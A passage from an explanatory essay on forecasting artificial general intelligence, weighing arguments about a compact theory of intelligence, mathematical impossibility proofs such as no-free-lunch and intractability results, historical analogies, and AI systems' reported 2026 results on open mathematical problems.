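Carl Shulman, who studies the future of AI, argued that AGI is unusually likely in a period when the computing power for AI is growing much faster than before, because researchers are quickly passing through the levels of computing power that might be enough. Benson-Tilsen accepts this only if every necessary input is growing, and he says the number of people thinking deeply about intelligence is growing much more slowly than computing power. He also doubts that people could simply rerun evolution on a computer. He expects most attempts would produce nothing interesting, and making one work would take major new ideas.

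The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had pointed out that animal breeders succeed without understanding what goes on inside their animals. Benson-Tilsen replies that breeders start with genomes that evolution has already refined, while AI developers mostly start from random numbers. This difference weakens the comparison between AI development and animal breeding. If developers were altering detailed copies of human brains instead, he would expect AGI considerably sooner.

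But developers have some refined material, because people have spent thousands of years working out the concepts in the text that LLMs learn from. Benson-Tilsen would say that LLMs owe too much of their ability to this human work. He thought their concepts came mostly from the data and, unlike human concepts, would not grow or change to fit new situations. He predicted that even an LLM that kept training would not quickly form new concepts the way people do.

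That prediction now looks wrong in at least one setting. When its memory was preserved between moves, GPT-6 Astra learned the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 at least as efficiently as people. But the games don't test the ability to form a new scientific concept over several years, which is much closer to what he had in mind. He may therefore still be right that some ideas are missing, but forecasters shouldn't adopt a probability from 2023 without adjusting it for what has happened since.

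Like McCarthy, Steven Byrnes believes that intelligence has a compact theory. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that there is a still undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that LLMs lack it. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm with some 100 million repeating units. He adds that the whole brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and that the same design let people invent rockets without further changes to it. He expects that once someone finds the core, a single gaming graphics card will be enough to train a human-level AI. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might then take 0–30 person-years of research. He estimates that AGI is "probably 5–25 years" away.

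The genome limits how complex the brain's initial design can be, which is some evidence that the brain uses a simple learning algorithm. But a simple design can still take a long time to develop. A short guide could explain the main ideas behind LLMs, yet it took many years of research to make them work as well as they do. Critics of Byrnes also expect weaker versions of any new method to appear first, run on large computer clusters and work in combination with existing systems, which would give some warning. Byrnes replies that a partial copy of the brain's algorithm may do nothing that LLMs can't already do until it is nearly complete. Nobody yet knows how the cortex works, so this claim is untested.

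### What the record to 2026 supports

People still dispute whether any system has reached the human level, so the record can only give a provisional verdict on the six consequences:

| Expected if intelligence follows from a few principles | Record to 2026 |
|---|---|
| A conceptual breakthrough | Partly supported |
| Little warning | Mostly contradicted |
| Brain-inspired AI before copied brains | Not properly tested |
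| Superhuman AIs much better at designing AI | Not yet testable |
| Sudden improvement past the human level | Not yet testable |
| Transparent and demonstrably safe AI | Contradicted so far |

A few general ideas, above all training large networks by gradient descent, replaced many hand-written techniques for separate tasks. This partly supports McCarthy's picture over the Swiss army knife. But the ideas needed vast amounts of data and computing power to produce today's systems, and Salamon and colleagues had listed the gradual addition of hardware as an alternative to a breakthrough.

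Progress has also been visible for years on the first ARC puzzles and on the list of ten human abilities. Scores on individual tests have risen with much less warning. The best models went from failing almost completely at ARC-AGI-3 to doing well on it in about six months, so the particular ability that a forecast depends on can improve suddenly even when overall progress is gradual.

The expectation about neuroscience applied only if AI progress came through neuroscience, but recent progress has come mainly from machine learning. The two expectations about superhuman AI can be tested only with an AI that is generally better than people. Current systems clearly lack the expected transparency, though Yudkowsky and Soares would count this against the systems rather than against the hope of understanding intelligence.

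The opposite expectations have a mixed record too. Salamon and colleagues were right that less intelligible AI would develop gradually and be opaque, but today's systems were not built by copying the brain's heuristics one by one. A forecaster should therefore estimate the pace of progress, the amount of warning and the transparency of the result separately, instead of deriving all three from a belief about whether intelligence has a compact theory. Anyone who expects a sudden breakthrough needs a specific reason to think current methods will be replaced. The most convincing reason would be a new learning algorithm that matched today's best systems on some hard task with a small fraction of their data and computing power.

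## Checking proofs that general intelligence is impossible or intractable

Engineers have made a lot of progress without a compact theory of intelligence, but some critics argue on mathematical grounds that AGI is impossible to build, or that building it would take an unrealistic amount of time and computing power. If a proof of either claim applied to real AI development, a forecaster should move nearly all the probability to "never", and no rise in test scores would justify moving it back.

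The mathematics in these arguments is often correct. The mistakes tend to come in the step from the mathematics to AI, so it helps to check each proof in the same order:

- *The formal problem.* What does the machine receive, what counts as success, and how much time and data may it use? The answer shouldn't contain the word "intelligence".
- *The assumption that carries the result.* Which condition could we not drop without losing the proof?
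- *The match with reality.* Does that condition hold in our world, and for the way people actually build AI?

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts sceptical arguments about language models by the type of limit they claim. A task may be uncomputable, so that no program could do it. It may be computable but take an absurd amount of time. A suitable program may exist, but nobody could find it from a feasible amount of data. Or the task may be beyond what a certain type of model can represent. Some sceptics hold instead that human thought isn't computation at all. Proving one of these limits doesn't prove another. For example, universal intelligence is uncomputable, but that is an obstacle to calculating a machine's score, not to building a machine that would score highly.

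Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, holds that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is uncomputable, and that no such argument has been generally accepted, unlike Turing's proof that the halting problem is uncomputable.

Even a rigorous proof supports a forecast of "never" only as strongly as we believe its key assumption. For example, if a forecaster gives the assumption a 1% chance of holding for real AI development, the proof justifies a probability of about 1% for "never".

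### No free lunch

In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready published the best-known *no-free-lunch theorems*. They proved that all methods of searching for a good solution do equally well on average across every possible problem, provided that they never check the same option twice. Wolpert had already proved similar results for learning from examples. Some people conclude from these results that a general-purpose learner is impossible.

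A small example shows how the result works. Suppose we have three samples of an unfamiliar liquid, at 10, 20 and 30 degrees, each labeled "yes" if it is solid and "no" if it isn't. A learner sees the first two labels and guesses the third. The samples can be labeled in eight ways. The table compares a learner that repeats the last label it saw with one that guesses the opposite.

| 10° | 20° | 30° | Repeats last label | Reverses last label |
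|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| yes | yes | no | wrong | right |
| yes | no | yes | wrong | right |
| yes | no | no | right | wrong |
| no | yes | yes | right | wrong |
| no | yes | no | wrong | right |
| no | no | yes | wrong | right |
| no | no | no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four cases out of eight. A cleverer learner could do no better, because once it has seen two labels, two possibilities remain, and they differ only in the third label. Any guess, whether it comes from a neural network, a chemist or a coin toss, is right for one of them and wrong for the other.

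The result depends on giving all eight labellings equal weight. But a real substance changes between solid and liquid at most once as it warms, which excludes "yes, no, yes" and "no, yes, no". In the six cases left, the learner that repeats the last label is right four times and the one that reverses it is right twice. The advantage grows with more data. With 100 temperatures, only 200 labellings have at most one change. A learner that sees 99 labels and repeats the last one is right for 198 of those labellings, or 99%. If all 2¹⁰⁰ labellings had equal weight, it would still be right only half the time.

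Giving every labelling equal weight means assuming that the world is almost certainly noise, because nearly all long sequences of labels are as patternless as coin tosses. People couldn't learn anything in such a world either, so if the theorems ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would also rule it out in people.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) points out that whether learning from experience works is a fact about our universe. The theorems contain no evidence about our universe, so they can't show that learning fails here. At most, they imply that "general" intelligence has to mean ability across the kinds of problem our world contains. They give forecasters no reason to assign any probability to general intelligence never being built.

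### Blum's speedup theorem

In 1967 the computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that some computable problems have no fastest program. For any program that solves such a problem, another is enormously faster on all but a finite number of inputs. We can choose the size of the speedup in advance. For instance, there is a problem for which any program that takes 2^t steps can be replaced by one that takes at most t, again with finitely many exceptions.

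If intelligence were like Blum's problems, it would have no best algorithm, which would fit Kosoy's suggestion that there may be an endless series of better and more complicated ones. But Blum constructed those problems for the proof, and nobody has shown that the tasks people do resemble them. Engineers also need only a program that is fast enough. And the speedup can fail on a finite set of inputs, which could include every input that anyone will ever meet. The theorem is a reason not to assume that intelligence has one perfect design, but it doesn't support a forecast that general intelligence will never be built.

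### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

A more recent proof is about learning from data, which is how developers build AI. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* to have proved that creating human-like or human-level AI this way is intractable.

A problem is *tractable* if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, n. For an input of size 100, a computer that runs a billion steps per second would finish a method that takes n³ steps in a thousandth of a second, but would need about 40 trillion years for one that takes 2ⁿ steps. To show that a problem is intractable, computer scientists often show that it is *NP-hard*. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, such as sudoku puzzles of any size. A problem is NP-hard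 if a fast method for solving it would give us a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build an AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation, s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a distribution called D. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that people might show in situation s. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, no longer than a given limit K, that chooses human-like behaviour more often than chance:

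probability that the choice is in B_s ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The fraction is the score that random choice would get. The margin, ε(n), may shrink as the situation's length, n, grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If there are two possible behaviours, only one of them is human-like, and the margin is 1/n, then for situations of 1,000 bits the program has to be right just 50.1% of the time. The learning method may also fail on most runs, as long as its chance of success doesn't shrink too quickly either.

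These terms are generous to Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data, may use any learning method that anyone will ever invent, and knows that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that thinking is a form of computation. The theorem covers even approximations that are barely better than guessing, so the common reply to hardness results, that an approximate solution will do, fails here.

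The proof uses another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. We receive strings of bits labelled yes or no, with a promise that either some short, fast program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to find out which. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this is intractable, even though the two cases look very easy to tell apart.

Now suppose that Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

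1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set K to the program length in the promise.
2. Run the learning method many times. Even if it succeeds only once in a thousand runs, the chance that 5,000 runs all fail is below 1%.
3. Test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one.
4. If that program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

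The answer would almost always be right. If a perfect program existed, the method would find one that beat chance, and if none existed, no program would beat chance. We would then have a fast solution to a problem that has no fast solution, so Dr. Ingenia's method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind". They regard today's systems as decoys, which seem human-like only until somebody tests them rigorously. They argue that building separate abilities and joining them wouldn't help, because a fast way to do that would be a fast way to build the whole mind. They accept that a human-like machine is possible in principle, although the Dutch trade publication Computable reports that van Rooij called human-level AGI "impossible".

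Part of their argument is aimed at people who say AGI is inevitable. They hold that nobody can say this without a tractable procedure that is sure to find AGI. That seems fair, but a forecaster who gives AGI a 60% chance by some date is not calling it inevitable. The forecast depends on whether "astronomically unlikely" is correct.

### What the proof assumes about the data

The result depends on an assumption about D, which van Rooij and colleagues introduce as the distribution of human behaviour. When they feed Perfect-vs-Chance to the learning method, D becomes whatever distribution that problem uses, which may have nothing to do with people. Guerzhoy objects that a method could learn well from human behaviour and still fail on those other distributions. Dr. Ingenia could have such a method without contradiction.

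The full proof, in an appendix, requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution". Guerzhoy agrees that the proof can succeed under that requirement, but it then shows only that no fast method can learn every function that a fast program can compute, which computer scientists already accepted. Human behaviour is much more structured than those functions need to be. For instance, a record of people's chess moves has to reflect the rules of chess.

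Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that are known to be feasible. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of pictures, leaves the mathematics unchanged and implies that learning to label those photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. A defender could answer that ImageNet is one fixed collection, whereas intractability concerns what happens as inputs grow. Guerzhoy's simpler example avoids this objection. Learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale is easy for pictures of any size, but the same proof would imply that this is intractable.

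Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound because Dr. Ingenia's conditions are easier than a real engineer's. Their problem is easier in several ways, but it is also harder in one, because it requires a method that works for every distribution. The real problem could therefore be easier than theirs.

To repair the proof, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and then show that this distribution is itself hard to learn. Here the lack of a formal definition is an obstacle to proving that AGI is out of reach.

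Another possible repair is to find a part of human behaviour that no machine could learn. People can encrypt a message with a secret list of random numbers, and no learner that lacks the list could predict the result. But another person couldn't predict it either, so the failure isn't evidence about intelligence. People can also carry out complicated published procedures with pen and paper. A machine would struggle to work out such a procedure from the procedure's inputs and outputs alone, but it may not have to, because its training data can include the instructions or even the code.

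### Hard problems with easy cases

Computer scientists usually judge a problem's difficulty by its worst case. When they call a problem intractable, they mean that every method is slow on some inputs. Those inputs may be rare and may never come up in practice.

Guerzhoy illustrates the difference with *satisfiability*, the problem of meeting a list of either-or conditions. For example, a host might want a guest list that obeys every rule in a set, with rules such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carol". The general problem is NP-hard. But if no rule mentions more than two people, the problem is easy, because each choice that matters forces the next one. If the rule is "invite Ann or Bob" and the host leaves out Ann, the host has to invite Bob, which may settle what happens to Carol, and so on until the list obeys every rule or the choices lead to a contradiction. The hardness of satisfiability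 in general therefore doesn't show that a list of two-person rules is hard.

Even large instances of an NP-hard problem can be solvable in practice. Finding the shortest tour of a set of points is NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers found a provably shortest tour of 85,900 points for a problem from chip design.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor made a complexity argument that doesn't involve learning. He held that human-level thinking requires solving the *frame problem*, which means working out what does and doesn't change when something happens. The problem is intractable in general, but Guerzhoy notes that the argument doesn't include the claim that people always solve it exactly. If people get by with rough solutions, a machine might too, so the argument shows at most that human-level thinking *may* be intractable for machines.

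Forecasters can't assume that the cases they care about are easy, though. Modern encryption relies on problems that seem to be hard in nearly every case, and human behaviour could turn out to be like that, but someone would have to show it separately. The no-free-lunch theorems average over all possible worlds, and the theorem about Dr. Ingenia concerns the worst possible data. A forecast depends on the data in one world, which neither result covers.

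### Whether human behaviour is a hard case

The best evidence that human behaviour is learnable comes from children, who learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. Their genes give them a head start, which is an example of an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to expect some patterns rather than others. Engineers build biases into their systems too. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet treat a shape in one corner of a picture much like the same shape in another. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch site for language and literature, describes the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models", but practical learners do rely on some assumptions. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. He allows that nobody may ever find the right biases for AGI, but he knows of no proof that they can't be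 found.

Language models are also evidence. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even the low standard they set, which is to do slightly better than chance. This is hard to believe, because a language model predicts the next piece of a human-written text from tens of thousands of possibilities and is right far more often than random choice would be. They could reply that this success is limited to simple situations and will disappear in more complicated ones. But current models can read inputs as long as a book, and more context generally improves their predictions. Rigorous tests do find errors that people wouldn't make, but a system can make many such errors and still do much better than chance.

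The formal problem also uses a different standard of success from most AGI forecasts. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds by doing what a person might do, whereas forecasters usually ask whether a machine can do a task as well as a person. GPT-6 Astra finished most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline, and forecasters wouldn't count that as a failure just because it didn't play like a human.

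Guerzhoy's reply appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original paper, but van Rooij and Guest still describe AI systems as decoys. In his taxonomy of the same year, Guerzhoy also argues from the existence of people. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either NP-hard problems have fast solutions or something exponentially unlikely happened. He finds it easier to believe that fast solutions exist, though few computer scientists accept that they do.

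This argument works better against a general claim that human-level minds are intractable to produce than against the theorem itself, because evolution did not learn from examples of human behaviour. Guerzhoy also allows that observers would find themselves on a planet where evolution got lucky, for instance in producing the first nervous systems, however rare such planets are. Children are a more direct counterexample. Luck on that scale might explain how the first human mind arose, but not why nearly every child learns to talk.

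The theorem supports "never" only if human behaviour is one of the hard cases despite this evidence, and every other route to AGI, including trial-and-error learning and copying the brain, also fails. That justifies putting the probability of both at well under 1%.

### The claim that minds are too complex to model

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. According to Rapaport's *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), they hold that human-level intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the human brain in software, which would take a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behaviour. They argue that nobody can build such a model, because the brain is a complex system and complex systems can't be modelled well enough to predict them.

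Complex systems, in Landgrebe and Smith's sense, behave in ways that depend on more than the last step or two of their history, and averaging over space or time loses information about them. Turbulence is one of the simplest examples. Conversation is another, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that no one could sample adequate training data for it from any distribution. They disagree here with van Rooij and colleagues, who give Dr. Ingenia such a distribution and assume that thinking is computation. Both arguments reach pessimistic conclusions, but a forecaster shouldn't treat either as confirming the other.

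The argument fails the first check, because it contains no formal problem. Landgrebe and Smith say that they mean impossibility "for a priori reasons of mathematics", and they give Turing's halting result as an example. Rapaport replies that Turing had a proof and they don't. He distinguishes two claims:

- Nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems.
- No such method can exist.

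They assert the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first. They write that complex systems don't fit any "known" type of model and that no "existing" form of mathematics can capture the nervous system. They expect mathematicians to discover new types of model, but say that modelling complex systems would take a bigger advance than the invention of calculus, and that physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg had ruled it out. Rapaport objects that this is an appeal to authority. He also notes that a complex-systems textbook they cite calls such systems "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

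Even if perfect models are impossible, AGI may not need them. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but Rapaport says what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. People drive imperfectly, and they manage in a complicated world with a very incomplete picture of it. Rapaport also rejects the premise that engineers have to emulate a brain. Most AI researchers want a machine that gets similar results, even if it works differently inside. Engineers already build steam engines and computers, which Landgrebe and Smith themselves count as systems that mathematics can't fully analyse.

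They come closest to a mathematical argument when they claim that any approximate model of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this to be about computing time and answers that some cases of a hard problem can still be easy. The claim sounds more like a point about chaos, which is why detailed weather forecasts fail after a couple of weeks. A model of a particular person would probably go wrong in the same way. But even an exact copy of that person would soon diverge from the original after slightly different experiences, and it would be no less intelligent. AGI doesn't have to say what a particular person would have said, as long as it responds sensibly to what happens.

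Rapaport's reply is also limited, because showing that AGI is logically possible doesn't show that anyone will build it soon, or ever. The same is true of travel to another star. If present techniques can't cope with complex systems and better ones are centuries away, Landgrebe and Smith would be right in practice, and forecasters should expect AGI very late.

But some of the practical limits they described have not held up well. They thought it impossible even to begin collecting the data for a network that could respond appropriately in any conversation. In July 2023 Rapaport wrote that ChatGPT arguably did respond appropriately, although he denied that it understood what it was saying. He also thought that engineers would have to combine deep learning with other methods, such as explicit programs for common sense, to reach AGI. That view is a reason to expect AGI later, but not to expect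 that it will never come.

The remaining possibility is that brains do something essential that no machine we can build will ever reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith haven't shown this, but nobody has disproved it either, so their argument can support perhaps a 1% chance that artificial general intelligence is never built. Forecasters should put any further weight they give the argument on late dates, and reduce that weight each time AI systems learn to handle another messy, unpredictable task.

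## Choosing comparisons with problems once judged beyond reach

Since no proof rules out AGI, people who argue about when it will arrive often cite historical examples. Optimists point out that a leading physicist dismissed nuclear power nine years before the first reactor ran. Sceptics answer that mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line. Both examples are accurate, but a forecaster still has to ask what AGI has in common with either.

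Most of these comparisons belong to one of three groups, and each group bears on a different question:

- *Notions made exact.* People had used a vague word for centuries before someone found a precise replacement, as happened with computation and information. These cases bear on whether intelligence could have a formal measure.
- *Overturned verdicts.* An expert declared that nobody would ever explain or achieve something, and later work proved the expert wrong. These cases bear on how far to trust people who say that AGI can't be built.
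- *Exactly stated problems.* Everyone knew what would count as a solution, but for a long time nobody could find one. These cases bear on how long a hard search can last.

### Computation and information

Before 1936, mathematicians had no exact definition of a mechanical procedure. They could recognize one, such as long division, and for most purposes that was enough. But David Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given statement in formal logic has a proof. Showing that no such procedure exists required a claim about all possible procedures, and therefore a definition. Turing based his, the Turing machine, on what a person does when calculating on paper.

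Alonzo Church had also proposed a definition, based on rewriting formulas. Kurt Gödel had one based on systems of equations, and Emil Post published one much like Turing's in the same year. Although these definitions started from different ideas, mathematicians proved that they all cover exactly the same procedures. Gödel, who had found Church's proposal unconvincing, accepted the result after reading Turing's analysis.

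Definitions of intelligence have not converged in this way. The definitions Chen graded differ on bacteria and children, for example, and a system could do well on the list of ten human abilities but badly on Chollet's measure. If two definitions based on different concepts were proved equivalent, that would be strong evidence that "intelligence" has an exact meaning to be discovered.

Claude Shannon's measure of information, published in 1948, succeeded for a different reason. He ignored what messages mean and considered only how probable each one is. If a source sends symbols with probabilities p, each symbol carries on average

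H = −Σ p log₂ p

bits of information. A fair coin gives 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten gives only 0.47, because most tosses are no surprise. Shannon proved that only this formula, apart from the choice of unit, meets a short list of reasonable conditions. He also proved that nobody can compress a source's messages below an average of H bits per symbol. The price was some loss of what Carnap called similarity, because by this measure a page of random letters carries more information than a page of Shakespeare.

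People did not need formal definitions to build things. They had been calculating for thousands of years before Turing defined computation and sending telegrams for about a century before Shannon defined information. The definitions mainly helped people find limits. For example, Shannon proved that any noisy channel has a maximum rate at which people can send messages with almost no errors, and engineers did not find practical codes that came close to that rate until 1993. These cases suggest that intelligence may one day have a formal measure, but they give little reason to change a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

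### Experts who said "never"

Many people once believed that living things depend on a special force that physics and chemistry could never explain. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable* quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin, who said in 1903 that biologists were coming to accept "something beyond mere gravitational, chemical, and physical forces". He was speaking outside his field, and the evidence was already against him. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler had made urea, a substance found in urine, without using an animal. In 1897 Eduard Buchner had shown that juice pressed from yeast could ferment sugar without living cells.

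In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. He assumed they would need a sample. But each element gives off and absorbs its own set of colours, and in 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out how to identify elements from their light.

The best-known verdict that an engineering problem was beyond reach came from Ernest Rutherford, who had done more than anyone to explain the atom. In September 1933 he said that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, firing particles at atoms, because nearly all the particles missed and the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and soon thought of a chain reaction, in which each neutron that hits an atom releases more neutrons, but he didn't know of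 an element that would do this. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team ran the first reactor in December 1942.

Comte and Rutherford both assumed that the only method they could think of was the only one possible. Someone who says that engineers can't build what they can't define may be making the same mistake. But only Rutherford was talking about building something. Comte and Kelvin were wrong about what science could explain, so their mistakes are better evidence that intelligence could have a compact theory than that anyone will build AGI.

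Forecasters also can't get a date from the overturned verdicts, because they lasted for very different lengths of time. Comte's stood for 24 years and Rutherford's for nine, while belief in a vital force faded over more than a century. These cases are a good reason to doubt claims that artificial general intelligence will never be built, but a forecast that it will be built soon needs other evidence.

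### Fermat's Last Theorem and P versus NP

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is a whole number greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it down in about 1637, and Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. As Physics World notes, the theorem looks simple, but Wiles had to develop many new tools to prove it. People can therefore state a goal exactly centuries before anyone reaches it, so a perfect definition of AGI would not by itself mean that AGI was close.

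P versus NP is the question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Computer scientists have had an exact statement of it since 1971, and it remains open.

Mathematical problems once judged beyond reach are poor models for AGI, though people sometimes cite them as such. A proof with one serious gap is not a proof, whereas an AI system that can do most of a job can already make money. Companies can spend that money on the next system, so partial success speeds up later work in AI, which it rarely did in mathematics. Engineers can also succeed with any of many designs, as long as it works well enough.

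A conjecture stays the same while people work on it. Mathematicians in 1637 and 1994 would have agreed on what Wiles had to prove to settle Fermat's Last Theorem. Forecasters have not agreed on what would count as AGI.

If Benson-Tilsen is right that AGI depends on several missing ideas, the comparison makes more sense for each idea than for AGI as a whole, because finding one might be something like proving a conjecture.

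### How long conjectures stay open

The research group AI Impacts collected data for this purpose, as described in *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal 2020). The group took the conjectures it found on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was proposed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. It then estimated what share of conjectures remain open after any given number of years.

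The difficulty is that some conjectures are still open, so nobody knows how long they will last. Leaving them out would make mathematics look too easy. The group used a standard statistical method, the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts an open conjecture for as long as people have observed it and then drops it. Here is an invented example with four conjectures:

| Conjecture | Years observed | Status | Estimated share still open |
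|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | Solved | 3/4 |
| B | 50 | Open | 3/4 |
| C | 80 | Solved | 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8 |
| D | 200 | Open | 3/8 |

One of the four conjectures is solved at 20 years, which leaves three quarters unsolved. We have no data on conjecture B after year 50, so only C and D remain in the sample at year 80. One of those two is solved then, which halves the estimated unsolved share to three eighths. If we had looked only at the solved conjectures, we would have concluded that every conjecture is solved within 80 years.

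The real data closely fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. On that curve, an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being resolved in any one year, a 6% chance within ten years and a 26% chance within fifty. The chance doesn't depend on how long the conjecture has been open. About one conjecture in eight would stay open as long as Fermat's did.

Bergal warns that the sample is biased. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the half-life look too short, or if it was unusually hard, which would make the half-life look too long. The sample had few data points for the last hundred years, and the published summary doesn't give the total number of conjectures. She suggests using the result only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones. Davidson made conjectures one of his reference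 classes the following year.

### What AI did to open problems in 2026

The curve covers a period when people did nearly all the work, and that period seems to have ended in 2026. AI systems had already helped with the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. According to Scientific American, most of this help was advanced literature search, but in at least two cases a language model found an original proof with little human input.

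On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's system produced a proof that it can. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, at an estimated cost of $6–10 million.

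On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 372 groups of results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* says that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them. Further claims followed in October and November, and by late November this was the position on the main ones:

| Problem | Who claimed what | What outsiders have checked |
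|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | OpenAI: a smooth flow can break down | The computer proof runs, and mathematicians generally think it correct |
| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge: a smooth flow can still break down | No full check is possible until they release a missing data file |
| The problems in the 722 manuscripts | OpenAI: solutions or significant progress on hundreds | Computers can check many of the proofs, but not yet all |
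| Yang–Mills, first half | OpenAI: the theory is mathematically sound | Five outside physicists accept the result |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude: it is true | Specialists in computer proof have certified it |
| VP versus VNP | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately: they differ | Three independent programs accept Anthropic's proof |

Most of this checking relies on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the right statement. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities describe how they made that check for the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 claim about how the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had released 17 million lines of code.

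The communities made four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's shared library. Dozens of people ran the code without errors. Two programs confirmed that the final theorem matched the one in the library. Several independent checkers accepted the raw proof, including two that have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof. The mathematician James Maynard, quoted in Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, was 98 or 99% certain that the result was correct.

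The checks on other results were less thorough. OpenAI itself convened the five physicists who assessed its work on Yang–Mills theory, which underlies three of the four fundamental forces. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they compared the Lean code with the problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI had not published. The second half of the problem is still open.

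The prize is also some way off, because the Clay institute considers a solution only after it has been in print for two years and won general acceptance, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. The institute said that the Navier–Stokes problem had "apparently been settled". Its rules allow an outside force, such as stirring, in a proof that a flow can break down, and OpenAI's proof uses one. Mathematicians also wanted to know what happens without a force, so a proof could satisfy even a careful official statement of a problem and leave part of the original question open.

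P versus NP remains unsolved. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) says that OpenAI tried its model on all six open prize problems in September, including this one. VP versus VNP is a related algebraic problem from 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of n² numbers. The determinant is easy to calculate, but the conjecture is that calculating the permanent takes a number of additions and multiplications that grows faster than any fixed power of n.

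Computer scientists have long considered VP versus VNP a warm-up for P versus NP, Aaronson notes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The new proofs show that the minimum number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of n, but the lower bound they establish is well below the roughly 2ⁿ steps of the best known method. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) stresses that the proofs don't settle P versus NP, but reports that Aaronson now feels for the first time that a proof of that may not be far off.

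### What the new results change

The old half-life now looks like a poor guide even to mathematics. Six prize problems were open at the start of 2026. If each had a 0.6% chance of being solved that year, independently of the others, the chance that two or more would be solved was about 1 in 2,000. By late November, two had solutions that computers had checked. These solutions weren't independent, because the same kind of technology produced both. A half-life calculated from past cases assumes that people will keep working in much the same way, and a new method can invalidate it for hundreds of problems at once.

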